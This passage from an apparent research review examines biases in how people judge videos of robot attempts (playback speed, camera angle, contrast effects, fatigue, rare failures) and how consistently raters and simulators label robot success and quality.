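The study also varied how much play officials saw. Every clip lasted six seconds, so the real-time version showed six seconds of play, while the slow version showed only one and a half, centered on the contact, with less of the run-up. That makes the experiment closer to a real video review, but a weaker test of speed alone than the one by Spitz and colleagues. Both studies suggest that officials see the worst tackles as worse in slow motion, but their results differ for milder tackles.

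Slow motion is more clearly useful for questions of fact. Spitz and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which it helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially in the crowd of players at a corner kick. Soccer's rule-makers advise officials to use it for facts such as the point of contact, but to judge the intensity of an offence at normal speed. By analogy, slow motion should help a rater see whether a gripper touched a glass, but it may change how rough the robot's handling of the glass seems.

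Telling raters to allow for the playback speed may not be enough, because people judge that speed poorly. Steinhof and colleagues cite research by Sperl's group suggesting that viewers underestimate how much a video has been slowed, and so think the action took longer than it did. Viewers also adapt to slow motion, and Mather and Breivik report that after someone has watched it for a while, real-time movement can look up to 30% faster than it is. The University of Lincoln's *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)* describes experiments in which 30 seconds of exposure followed by five-second top-ups was enough to produce such a shift. A rater who has just watched a batch of slowed rollouts might therefore find the next one, played at normal speed, too hasty.

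These errors could be worse when people judge robots. Rossi's group, also cited by Steinhof and colleagues, found that people had more trouble noticing a change of speed in scenes such as water waves than in clips that included a person. People know roughly how fast a person pours tea, but few know how fast a particular robot arm normally moves. The closest evidence on artificial agents is a finding, cited in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, that people saw less intention in animated figures that appeared to move faster. This agrees with Caruso's result, but both results concern intent, which people rating robots seldom have to judge.

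### Camera position

Police record many incidents with cameras on officers' chests, on car dashboards, or both. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, ran eight experiments comparing the two views, in which viewers rated intent from 1 to 7. The table gives five of the experiments.

| What people watched | Participants | Body camera | Dashboard camera | Cohen's d |
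|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real police incidents | 250 | 5.10 | 5.61 | 0.43 |
| Staged bump between two men | 105 | 2.66 | 3.25 | 0.41 |
| Staged bump between two women | 220 | 2.79 | 3.58 | 0.49 |
| Staged deliberate acts, wearer's body out of view | 308 | 4.97 | 6.40 | 1.01 |
| Real traffic incident, with police report | 203 | 3.09 | 3.63 | 0.39 |

For the bump between two women, Turner and colleagues report a d of 0.29, but their averages and their test statistic both imply 0.49. Across all eight experiments, they estimate a correlation of 0.30 between the camera used and the rating (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38), which corresponds to a d of about 0.6.

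The body camera seems to lower ratings of intent because it hides the person wearing it. In the experiment on deliberate acts, an actor knocked over a cup or kicked a trash can. When the body camera showed the actor's arms or feet, the average intent rating was 6.46, about the same as for the dashboard view. In another experiment, adding the wearer's name and photograph barely changed the ratings, so viewers apparently needed to see the body move. Asking viewers to imagine themselves in the officer's position didn't change the gap between cameras either.

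These acts were deliberate, so the lower ratings were less accurate. The size of the effect is less certain because the actors performed each act separately for each camera, and small differences in movement may have remained despite rehearsal. The bumps are a cleaner test because the cameras filmed them simultaneously, and the effect there was about half as large.

A change in ratings also doesn't reliably predict a change in decisions. Participants in the traffic experiment were eligible for jury duty in Illinois. Of those who read the police report and watched the body camera footage, 48.6% would have charged the officer with assault, compared with 70.6% of those who saw the dashboard footage. People who only read the report gave the lowest ratings of intent, averaging 2.10, yet 73.4% of them would have charged him. Turner and colleagues did not expect this result and could not fully explain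 it.

A robot's wrist camera resembles a body camera, since it shows the gripper and little of the arm. If the finding carries over, raters may respond less strongly to a clumsy movement in wrist footage than in footage from across the room. This is a guess, because judging clumsiness differs from judging intent.

The angle of the camera raises a more mechanical problem, and this one applies to robots directly. On the rings, a gymnast performing a cross must hold both arms horizontal. Suppose the arms slope 10 degrees. A distant camera straight in front records 10 degrees. If the camera moves to the side at the same height, the arms look shorter but their vertical drop stays the same, so the slope looks steeper:

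tan(apparent slope) = tan(true slope) / cos(camera's angle from the front)

From 60 degrees to the side, the 10-degree slope looks like about 19 degrees. From the same position, an upright object such as a peg that leans 10 degrees to the left or right, as seen from the front, appears to lean only 5 degrees, so a single camera can exaggerate one fault while concealing another.

People can partly correct for the effect of camera viewpoint if they know what they are looking at. Plessner and Schallies (2005), in *Judging the cross on rings*, showed 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople photographs of crosses, taken simultaneously from different viewpoints, and asked how far the arms were from horizontal. The judges did much better overall. Their experience with the human body in this position may have helped, and a rater new to a particular robot would lack similar experience with it. The experiment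 used still photographs, so it doesn't show how well either group would judge video.

Changing the camera view does not always affect judgments. In Mather and Breivik's study, half of the officials saw only wide views of the incidents and half saw only close views from another position. The two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly.

### The performance that came before

A British experiment by Yeates's group gives the clearest evidence that watching one recording can change how people judge the next. The researchers asked 41 physicians to score videos of first-year doctors interviewing patients. Twenty physicians began with three good performances and 21 with three poor ones. All then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale.

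Physicians who had seen good performances gave the borderline doctors an average of 2.7, and those who had seen poor ones gave 3.4, a difference of 0.67 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07). This had a large effect on who failed, because the borderline performances lay close to the pass-fail boundary. Physicians gave a failing score in 55% of assessments after seeing good performances and in 24% after seeing poor ones.

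Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because the score moves away from the standard of the earlier performances. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to patient interviews, which have little to do with physical movement. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review, reports it in clinical and non-clinical exams and in several countries. The review also reports that examiners have little insight into their own susceptibility, so asking raters whether the previous clip influenced them is a poor check.

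Gymnastics scores seem to move the other way, toward the previous gymnast's mark. *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) supplemented an analysis of the 2004 Olympics with laboratory studies of students and judges. Slate (2012) puts the Olympic effect at up to two-tenths of a point. But according to *Cultural Bias* (2020), Rotthoff found no such effect at the 2009 world championships, which had no team competition to group strong gymnasts together. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found a contrast effect at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics, with scores moving away from the previous dive's.

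One proposed explanation is that judges move a score toward the previous one when the two athletes seem alike, and away from it when they notice differences. If so, a rater watching ten rollouts of one policy might score them too much alike, and a rater switching between a good policy and a bad one might exaggerate the difference between them. These errors would be hard to correct afterward, because an evaluator wouldn't know which way to adjust the scores. Showing each rater the rollouts in a different random order is safer, since it keeps the errors from consistently favoring one policy.

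### What raters expect to see

Gymnastics coaches usually put their best performer last, and judges know this. Plessner (1999), in *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, had 48 judges score videos of a men's team competition in which the same routines appeared either first or fifth in the team's order. Routines tended to score higher in fifth place, but only on some judging tasks, depending on the difficulty of the task. Tran (2004), in *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"*, describes an earlier experiment by Scheer that swapped the first and fourth competitors between two versions of a 1973 meet and also found an advantage for the later place.

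Later routines may also have an advantage because judges who have seen only one routine avoid very high marks, to leave room for better ones. This could happen even if the judges had no expectations about the later routines. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, point to the same avoidance of extreme scores early in singing contests and figure skating. Plessner's judges, however, also differed in how they recorded single elements of the routine, which suggests that expectation affected what they saw and not only how they used the scale.

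Expectations can even change where people see a hand. *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception* (McDonough and Bach, 2023) describes experiments by Hudson's group in which people watched a hand reach for an object and disappear partway, then marked where it had vanished. People placed a straight reach too high when an obstacle stood in the way, as though the hand had started to go over it, and placed an unnecessarily high reach too low when the way was clear. In both cases, they remembered a more sensible movement than the one they had seen.

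Robot arms often take odd routes, so a rater with the same tendency could miss part of a wasteful detour or think an arm cleared an obstacle by more than it did. But people may not expect efficiency from a machine, which would weaken the effect.

Knowing a performer's record also creates expectations. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* found that figure skating judges rely on scores from the first stage of an event when they mark the second, despite instructions not to. This kind of bias may fade as raters see more for themselves. *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* cites a study in which bias from prior information about trainees had disappeared by the fourth encounter. An engineer who scores only one or two rollouts of a new policy, knowing that colleagues expect it to be better, wouldn't get the repeated exposure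 that may reduce the bias.

### Errors remembered from an earlier clip

Diane Ste-Marie has studied how judges see an error because the gymnast made it last time. In her experiments, judges watch a series of short gymnastics elements and say whether each contains an error of form. They later judge a second series, in which some elements are new, some repeat the earlier performance, and some show an earlier element with the form changed from good to bad or from bad to good.

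Ste-Marie (1989), in *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics*, reports that judges correctly assessed 79% of the elements that were unchanged from an earlier viewing, 75% of the new ones and 72% of the changed ones. Compared with judging new elements, earlier viewing improved accuracy when the element was unchanged and slightly reduced it, by about three extra mistakes per 100 elements, when the element had changed. Tran describes a version with fifteen judges, who more often reported errors that weren't there if the earlier clip of the same move had contained an error.

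In *Prior Processing Effects on Gymnastic Judging*, the published version of the work, Ste-Marie and Lee (1991) found similar effects in novice and expert judges. Warning the judges and changing the procedure reduced the bias but did not remove it. In *Enduring memory-influenced biases in gymnastic judging*, Ste-Marie and Valiquette (1996) found the same pattern after a day and after a week.

Ste-Marie (2003), in *Memory biases in gymnastic judging*, repeated the result with new clips. The bias remained when the gymnast wore a different bodysuit, but it was significantly weaker when a different gymnast performed the element. People who rate robots often watch the same arm attempt the same task at the same table before and after training, which resembles the conditions in which the bias was strongest. But a rater who has seen 30 attempts has many conflicting memories, so any single failure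 may have little influence.

### Shifted scores, reversed comparisons and side-by-side viewing

A bias does less harm when it affects all performances equally. If slow motion makes raters equally stricter with every recording, the policies' ranking stays the same, although some success labels may change.

The same bias can reverse a comparison when it affects only one of the performances. For example, software that fits a 10-second attempt and a 20-second attempt into clips of equal length plays the longer one at twice the speed of the shorter one. Contrast effects are also uneven, because they depend on which performances the rater has just seen. Suppose half of the 0.67-point difference in the physicians' scores came from good performances lowering the next score and half from poor ones raising it. A doctor who deserves 3.2 but follows good colleagues would get about 2.9, while one who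 deserves 3.0 but follows poor colleagues would get about 3.3.

Watching two trajectories side by side equalizes some conditions but not others. The table is based on how each effect works, not on a direct test of side-by-side viewing.

| Effect | What side-by-side viewing removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Playback speed | Differences between clips, if both play at the same speed | Any change in how large the gap between them looks |
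| Camera position | Differences between viewpoints | Faults that the shared viewpoint hides in only one clip |
| Preceding performance | Most of the influence of earlier clips, which precede both | The influence of the two clips on each other |
| Expectation | Nothing, if the rater knows which policy is which | A preference for the policy expected to win |
| Memory | Nothing | Errors remembered from earlier clips of one policy |

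When a rater compares two clips, each affects how the other is judged, but this is mostly harmless in a preference label. Contrast makes the better attempt look even better, which doesn't change the winner. The effect matters only if the rater must also say how much better the winner was.

A shared camera is a more serious problem. If one peg leans 10 degrees straight toward a distant camera and another leans 5 degrees sideways, the worse peg looks upright and the better one looks crooked. Most raters would choose the worse attempt, and playing the two clips together would make them more likely to do so.

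Hiding the policies' names and varying which one appears on the left removes much of the expectation effect, although a rater who has watched a policy many times may recognize how it moves. The effect of memory is harder to remove. An evaluator could give earlier and later versions of a policy to different raters. Ste-Marie makes a similar suggestion in Tran's article, that gymnastics judges rotate between events.

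Seeing both attempts at once also makes small differences easier to detect. Koshmanova and Sawada (2019) cite experiments in which people could detect smaller differences in orientation between two lines when the lines appeared together than when one followed the other. That should help raters compare two pegs that are both nearly straight. The advantage is less certain with moving images, because a rater can look directly at only one clip at a time and may miss a brief slip in the other.

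In *The effects of repeated viewings on the accuracy of judging selected gymnastics*, vault scores came closer to the reference scores when judges watched a routine more than once. On the uneven bars, scores were already reasonably accurate after one viewing, and further viewings mainly made them less variable.

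## Fatigue, long sessions and rare failures

People who label robot data may watch hundreds of recordings in a row. If they catch fewer failures toward the end, fatigue could explain the drop in three ways. They may get worse at telling a failure from a success. They may see the difference as well as before but want stronger evidence before they report a failure. Or they may stop examining the recordings and repeat the usual answer.

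### How hits and false alarms tell the changes apart

Signal detection theory separates what a rater can see from what the rater is willing to report. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. Applied to robots, the theory assumes that each recording gives the rater some amount of evidence of failure. Failures usually give more evidence than successes, but the amounts overlap. The rater reports a failure whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from failures and the average evidence from successes, measured in standard deviations.

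Two rates are enough to calculate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures that the rater reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good runs that the rater wrongly reports as failures:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1. A positive threshold means the rater is reluctant to report failures. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate alone, which also depends on the threshold.

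The table shows an imaginary rater at the start of a session and after each kind of change.

| State of the rater | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session (sensitivity 2, threshold 0) | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Threshold rises to 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Rater answers "success" without looking at 18% of recordings | 69% | 13% |

Hits fall to 69% in all three cases, and only the false alarms differ. But even the false alarms aren't enough to identify careless repetition. When the formulas are applied to the last row, the rater appears to have lost some sensitivity (down to 1.6) and raised the threshold (to 0.3), although neither changed on the recordings the rater examined. Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn about this confusion in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research.

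A higher threshold can also be mistaken for lost sensitivity when false alarms are very rare from the start, because hits fall but false alarms can't fall any further.

### Watching for brief signals

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They too missed more signals after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decrement, but urging observers to pay attention had no effect.

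Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what declines over a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change to a higher threshold for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. See and colleagues later combined 138 conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

Thomson's group argued that much of this apparent loss comes from tasks with too few false alarms. Their participants looked for words that named four-legged animals, and some also saw words for other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted all responses. When they counted only responses to the targets and these other creatures, the loss disappeared but the higher threshold for responding remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm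 rates and lapses of attention can create a false loss of sensitivity, but think it is wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

Side-by-side viewing might limit the loss of sensitivity over a long session, but the evidence is mixed. An early review by Parasuraman suggested that sensitivity falls only when items come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard, as when rating single clips one after another. But in fast tasks that involved judging physical features such as brightness, See's group found declines of about the same size whether observers could see everything they had to compare (0.74) or had to remember the standard (0.72).

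### Reading mammograms for hours

Unlike someone watching a clock, a person rating a recording can usually pause and replay it. Mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, also stay on the screen until the reader decides.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analyzed the decisions of 360 experts in England who read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case without a break of at least 20 minutes. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly, so the fall in recalls meant fewer false alarms.

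The order of the cases doesn't explain the drop in recalls. In half of the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' threshold for recall rose. If the experts began by recalling many women with only slight signs of cancer, a higher threshold would remove mostly false alarms.

The study gives weaker evidence that experts kept finding cancers equally well. Each additional five cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, the odds would drop by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% drop to a 3% rise. The study contrasts this result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. But the 0.998 estimate implies a drop of about 4% over the same number,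 so the two studies may agree.

A similar rise in the threshold for labeling failures could distort a comparison of robots. If a rater watches all of policy A's rollouts and then all of policy B's, B may receive fewer failure labels because it came later. Raters may also miss brief errors, such as a gripper that slips for half a second. Unlike a tumor, which stays visible in the image, the slip is over quickly, like a jump of Mackworth's clock hand, and the rater can see it again only by replaying the clip.

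### Rare failures

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and a 2005 study by Wolfe's group drew wide attention to it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload. With these included, about 1% of the cases had cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the work. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

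| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at the practice, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

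A higher threshold probably accounts for only part of the difference. If the radiologists had told cancers from normal cases as well as they did in the laboratory, a threshold high enough to miss 30% of cancers would have cut false alarms to about 10%, half the observed rate. They may also have searched less thoroughly when they expected to find nothing. These estimates are rough because they rest on just 50 cases of each kind.

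People also miss dangers in video more often when those dangers are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analyzed experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. Drivers who received feedback on every answer missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. Rarity also raised the level of danger at which drivers reported a hazard half the time, by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 with feedback and by 0.13 without it. Raters who never learn whether their labels were right may therefore show a smaller prevalence effect.

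Mind wandering may cause many of these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the researchers attribute most of the prevalence effect to this. The evidence that the rarity of targets made people's minds wander is weaker, because the model that best fitted the detection results did not include that link.

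Haste is another cause of misses. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people respond more quickly when targets are rare. Song and Wolfe found that letting drivers correct their answers helped most with the most dangerous hazards. A button for undoing the last label might therefore prevent some misses.

### A thousand robot runs

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 trajectories, of which 10 (1%) contain a dangerous failure. Labeling that many by hand is realistic. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three experts label the quality of 908 robot runs. The error rates below come from the two mammogram settings, and the rates for judging robots could be higher or lower.

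| Result of reviewing 1,000 trajectories | 12% missed, 27% false alarms | 30% missed, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs missed, on average | 1.2 | 3 |
| Chance of catching all ten | 28% | 3% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged, on average | 267 | 198 |

The chances of catching all ten are calculated assuming that misses are independent. Even the better rater would probably overlook at least one dangerous run.

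Overall accuracy, like raw agreement, is misleading when failures are rare. The rater who misses 30% of failures labels about 80% of runs correctly, while someone who called every run safe without watching would be right 99% of the time. An evaluator who cares about danger needs the hit rate, the share of failures the rater catches, and measuring it requires recordings with known failures.

The ten failures may also all differ in kind, with each kind far rarer than 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

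If raters miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, they will overstate how much a policy has improved. Suppose an old policy fails in half its runs and a new one fails in 1%, and raters miss 12% of the old policy's failures and 30% of the new one's. They would find failures in 44% of the old policy's runs and 0.7% of the new one's, so a 50-fold improvement would look like about a 63-fold one.

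### Failures nobody told the rater to look for

People can miss something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 study by Drew's group, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

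A gorilla has no medical meaning, so missing it harms nobody. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more relevant experiment, in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Thirty-three failed to report a large breast mass in the last scan.

In another experiment in their review, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture and a suture near the center. Only 8% of those who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture. By analogy, a rater checking whether a peg is seated might overlook the robot's elbow knocking over a cup at the edge of the picture.

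Hults and colleagues caution that many medical studies don't meet the strict definition of inattentional blindness, which requires the object to be completely unexpected. For example, someone who notices the swab may start looking for other stray objects. That distinction matters less to an evaluator, who can ask raters to look for damage or collisions as well as success.

Experience does little to stop people from missing things they don't expect. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object. The difference was not statistically significant, and the studies were small.

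### Drift and repeated labels

Rater drift is a change over time in how someone applies the same standard. It doesn't always happen. The eye surgeons who rescored videos of corneal stitching after three months gave nearly the same total scores, but scoring eight videos is a poor test of a long session.

Labeling software can record drift as it happens. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Over the same period, two of the three students gave increasingly long runs of identical labels, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were working on autopilot.

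The runs are weak evidence of carelessness. Their average length rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Given the dataset's overall mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets, careful labeling in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6. A small change in the mix, or in how readily the students chose neutral, could account for much of the increase.

The time between the students' labels predicted agreement better. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students were supposed to work independently, yet for 901 tweets, all three labels came within the same minute. They may have been discussing their answers, which would have inflated the early agreement. Labeling speed had no visible relation to agreement, so a rater who speeds up isn't necessarily getting careless.

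Text lacks the movement and camera angles of a robot recording, so these figures can't predict how fast people's judgments of robot recordings drift. But an evaluator could keep the same kind of log and show raters a few earlier recordings again to see whether their verdicts have changed.

### Breaks and schedules

Some common schedules have experimental support, while others are based on custom or on laboratory findings from different tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Klein and their colleagues describe most of the examples below. The batch size for mammograms comes from *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for the English trial.

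| Schedule | Basis |
|---|---|
| A 30-second interruption every 5 minutes in a clock-watching task | Tested: detection declined much less |
| Baggage screening for 20 minutes, or for up to 60 with a choice of when to stop | Tested: no difference in simulated threats detected |
| Two mammogram readers working in opposite orders | Tested in over a million women: no benefit |
| Breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening | Official guidance |
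| Breaks every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening | Official rule |
| Mammograms in batches of 30 to 50, usually without a break | Custom, for workflow reasons |

Screeners in the baggage study's longer sessions could stop when they liked, so the study doesn't show that a compulsory hour is harmless. It also found signs of a decline over time when bags arrived quickly. Both points favor letting people who rate robots set their own pace and choose their own breaks.

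Breaks alone may not solve the problem of rare failures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Breaks can also change the threshold. The mammogram experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, then recalled fewer as each session went on. Showing two policies' rollouts in random order would keep one policy from being judged just after a break more often than the other, and it also guards against contrast effects.

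## How consistently people judge robots and simulated agents

A few robotics projects have collected the second opinions that Selvaraj and colleagues lacked. The raters in these projects mostly agreed more closely than surgeons do, but their tasks differed. Some decided whether an attempt had succeeded, some graded it, and others chose the better of two attempts.

### Whether the attempt succeeded

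In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one annotator label 6,500 attempts by a single policy at 65 short actions in simulated kitchens, such as placing a mug under a coffee dispenser. The annotator read the instruction, looked at the starting scene and examined frames from the end of each attempt, taken from three camera positions. The annotator followed a fixed written standard, could replay the whole attempt in unclear cases, and did not see how the simulator had scored it. The annotator judged 58% of the attempts successful.

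The starting scene matters because some tasks ask for a change from it. In one example, a robot was told to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up, but the knob stayed within the low range, so a rater who saw only the final frames could reasonably have called the attempt a success.

A second annotator independently relabeled a random 1,000 of the rollouts and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them (95% confidence interval 93.9% to 96.5%). If the second annotator passed the same share of attempts as the first, chance agreement was about 51%, because successes and failures were both common. Kappa is then (0.954 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.91.

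If the two annotators were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time. Their real error rate could be higher, because both applied the same standard to the same views, and each camera recorded at only 256 by 256 pixels.

People judging real robots agreed to a similar degree. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies for a two-armed robot on tasks such as coring an apple and setting a breakfast tray. The evaluators did not know which policy was running. As they watched, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped or dropped the apple. Other people later checked the answers for about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and found discrepancies in 2.31% of the success verdicts and 6.25% of the answers overall.

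The 2.31% corresponds to about 17 runs. Kappa for success would be about 0.95 if half the runs succeeded, and 0.87 if 90% did. Both values could be too high, because the checkers were reviewing existing answers and, if they could see them, may have accepted some they would not have given themselves.

The 6.25% discrepancy rate can affect a large share of forms because each form contains many answers. If each form had ten questions and discrepancies occurred independently, 48% of forms would contain at least one discrepancy. The Toyota team measured task completion as the share of milestones the robot reached, so with ten milestones, one wrong answer would change a run's score by ten percentage points.

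Errors in the success labels affected the comparison of policies less than chance did. The team ran each policy 50 times on each task under each set of conditions. At an error rate of 2.31%, about one label in 50 would be wrong. For a policy that succeeds half the time, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 3.5 successes in 50 runs. Mistaken labels would be a bigger problem if they consistently favored one policy, but hiding the policies' identities made that less likely.

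Raters can also agree on what a video shows but report different success rates because they stop watching at different times. In the Toyota team's tests, the evaluator decided when to end each run on the real robot, while the simulator ended every run at a fixed time. One task, turning a mug right side up, had a higher success rate on the real robot than in simulation. When the team counted only the real robot's successes within the simulator's time limit, its success rate was similarly low.

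### When people overrule the simulator

A simulator tracks where every object is, but the rules that turn those positions into verdicts can be poor, so its verdicts may not be a reliable independent check on human raters. The kitchen simulator's built-in rules agreed with the human labels on only 69.09% of the 6,500 rollouts, a kappa of about 0.39. They accepted 22% of the failures and rejected 37% of the successes.

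Lyu and colleagues explain that the rules test only part of each task. In one rollout, the simulator accepted a mug lying on its side, because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away. In another, it accepted a blender lid that touched the blender without covering the opening.

The researchers then ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting positions and compared the simulator's assessments with those of PROVE, an AI evaluator they had built.

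| Policy | Success rate, simulator | Success rate, PROVE | Disputed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.06% | 41.12% | 842 |
| RLDX-1 | 69.98% | 40.11% | 2,242 |
| PRTS | 66.08% | 43.91% | 2,637 |
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.75% | 46.29% | 2,956 |

The choice of evaluator changed the ranking. RLDX-1 came second by the simulator's verdicts and last by PROVE's, and Awomo-0.5I's lead shrank from 16.77 percentage points to 2.38. Annotators watched the videos of all 8,677 rollouts on which the two disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with PROVE in 95.42% of them.

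That percentage does not measure how well the annotators could tell success from failure, because in most disputes the simulator had passed the attempt and PROVE had failed it. For Awomo-0.5I, the simulator passed 2,630 more rollouts than PROVE did. The two disagreed on 2,956 rollouts, so the simulator must have passed and PROVE failed about 2,793 of them, with the reverse true of only 163. The same calculation for all four policies shows that the simulator passed the attempt in about 89% of the disputes. An annotator who called every disputed attempt a failure would therefore have agreed with PROVE 89% of the time.

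The annotators sided with the simulator only 397 times, so they must have accepted at least 547 of the 944 attempts that PROVE had passed and the simulator had failed. This is strong evidence that the simulator's rules were wrong in most of the disputed cases. The review did not include the 17,323 rollouts on which the two evaluators agreed, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong.

The simulator's rules were lenient with some policies but stricter than the human annotator on the original set of 6,500 rollouts, where they passed about 46% and the annotator passed 58%. The rules' leniency may vary because policies move differently. For example, a policy that completes a task but leaves the gripper near the object would fail a rule that requires the gripper to be away. The human standard may also have shifted, since the original annotator worked mainly from the final frames and the later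 annotators watched the videos.

### Grading the quality of an attempt

Grades leave more room for opinion than success labels do. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts score more than 6,000 recordings of real robots from 1 to 10. A learned policy controlled the robot in some recordings, and a person operated it remotely in others. The experts considered whether the robot completed the task, how smoothly it moved, whether it visibly collided with anything and how long it took. Scores from 1 to 3 meant low quality, 4 to 7 acceptable and 8 to 10 high.

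A single expert's scores had an ICC of 0.88, in the form that counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The nine surgeons who rated residents on one-question scales reached only 0.33 to 0.47. The average of the ten experts' scores had an ICC of 0.99, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, the average of two experts' scores would have an ICC of 0.94, above the 0.90 that Groenier and colleagues require for high-stakes decisions. A laboratory with raters this consistent would gain little by having ten of them score each rollout, and could divide more rollouts among them instead.

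The experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, but the results suggest that this had only a modest effect on their agreement. Because 37.4% of the attempts failed, it could have produced much of the agreement if everyone gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures. Success or failure alone had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' average scores, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation in their ranking. The correlation would have been much higher if every success had outscored every failure, so the experts must have rated some failures above some successes. Removing the 28% would lower the ICC for one expert only to about 0.84, assuming that the experts disagreed as much about successes as about failures.

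A stricter test would use only successful attempts. Valle and colleagues' experts sorted 908 runs, all successful, into three levels of quality.

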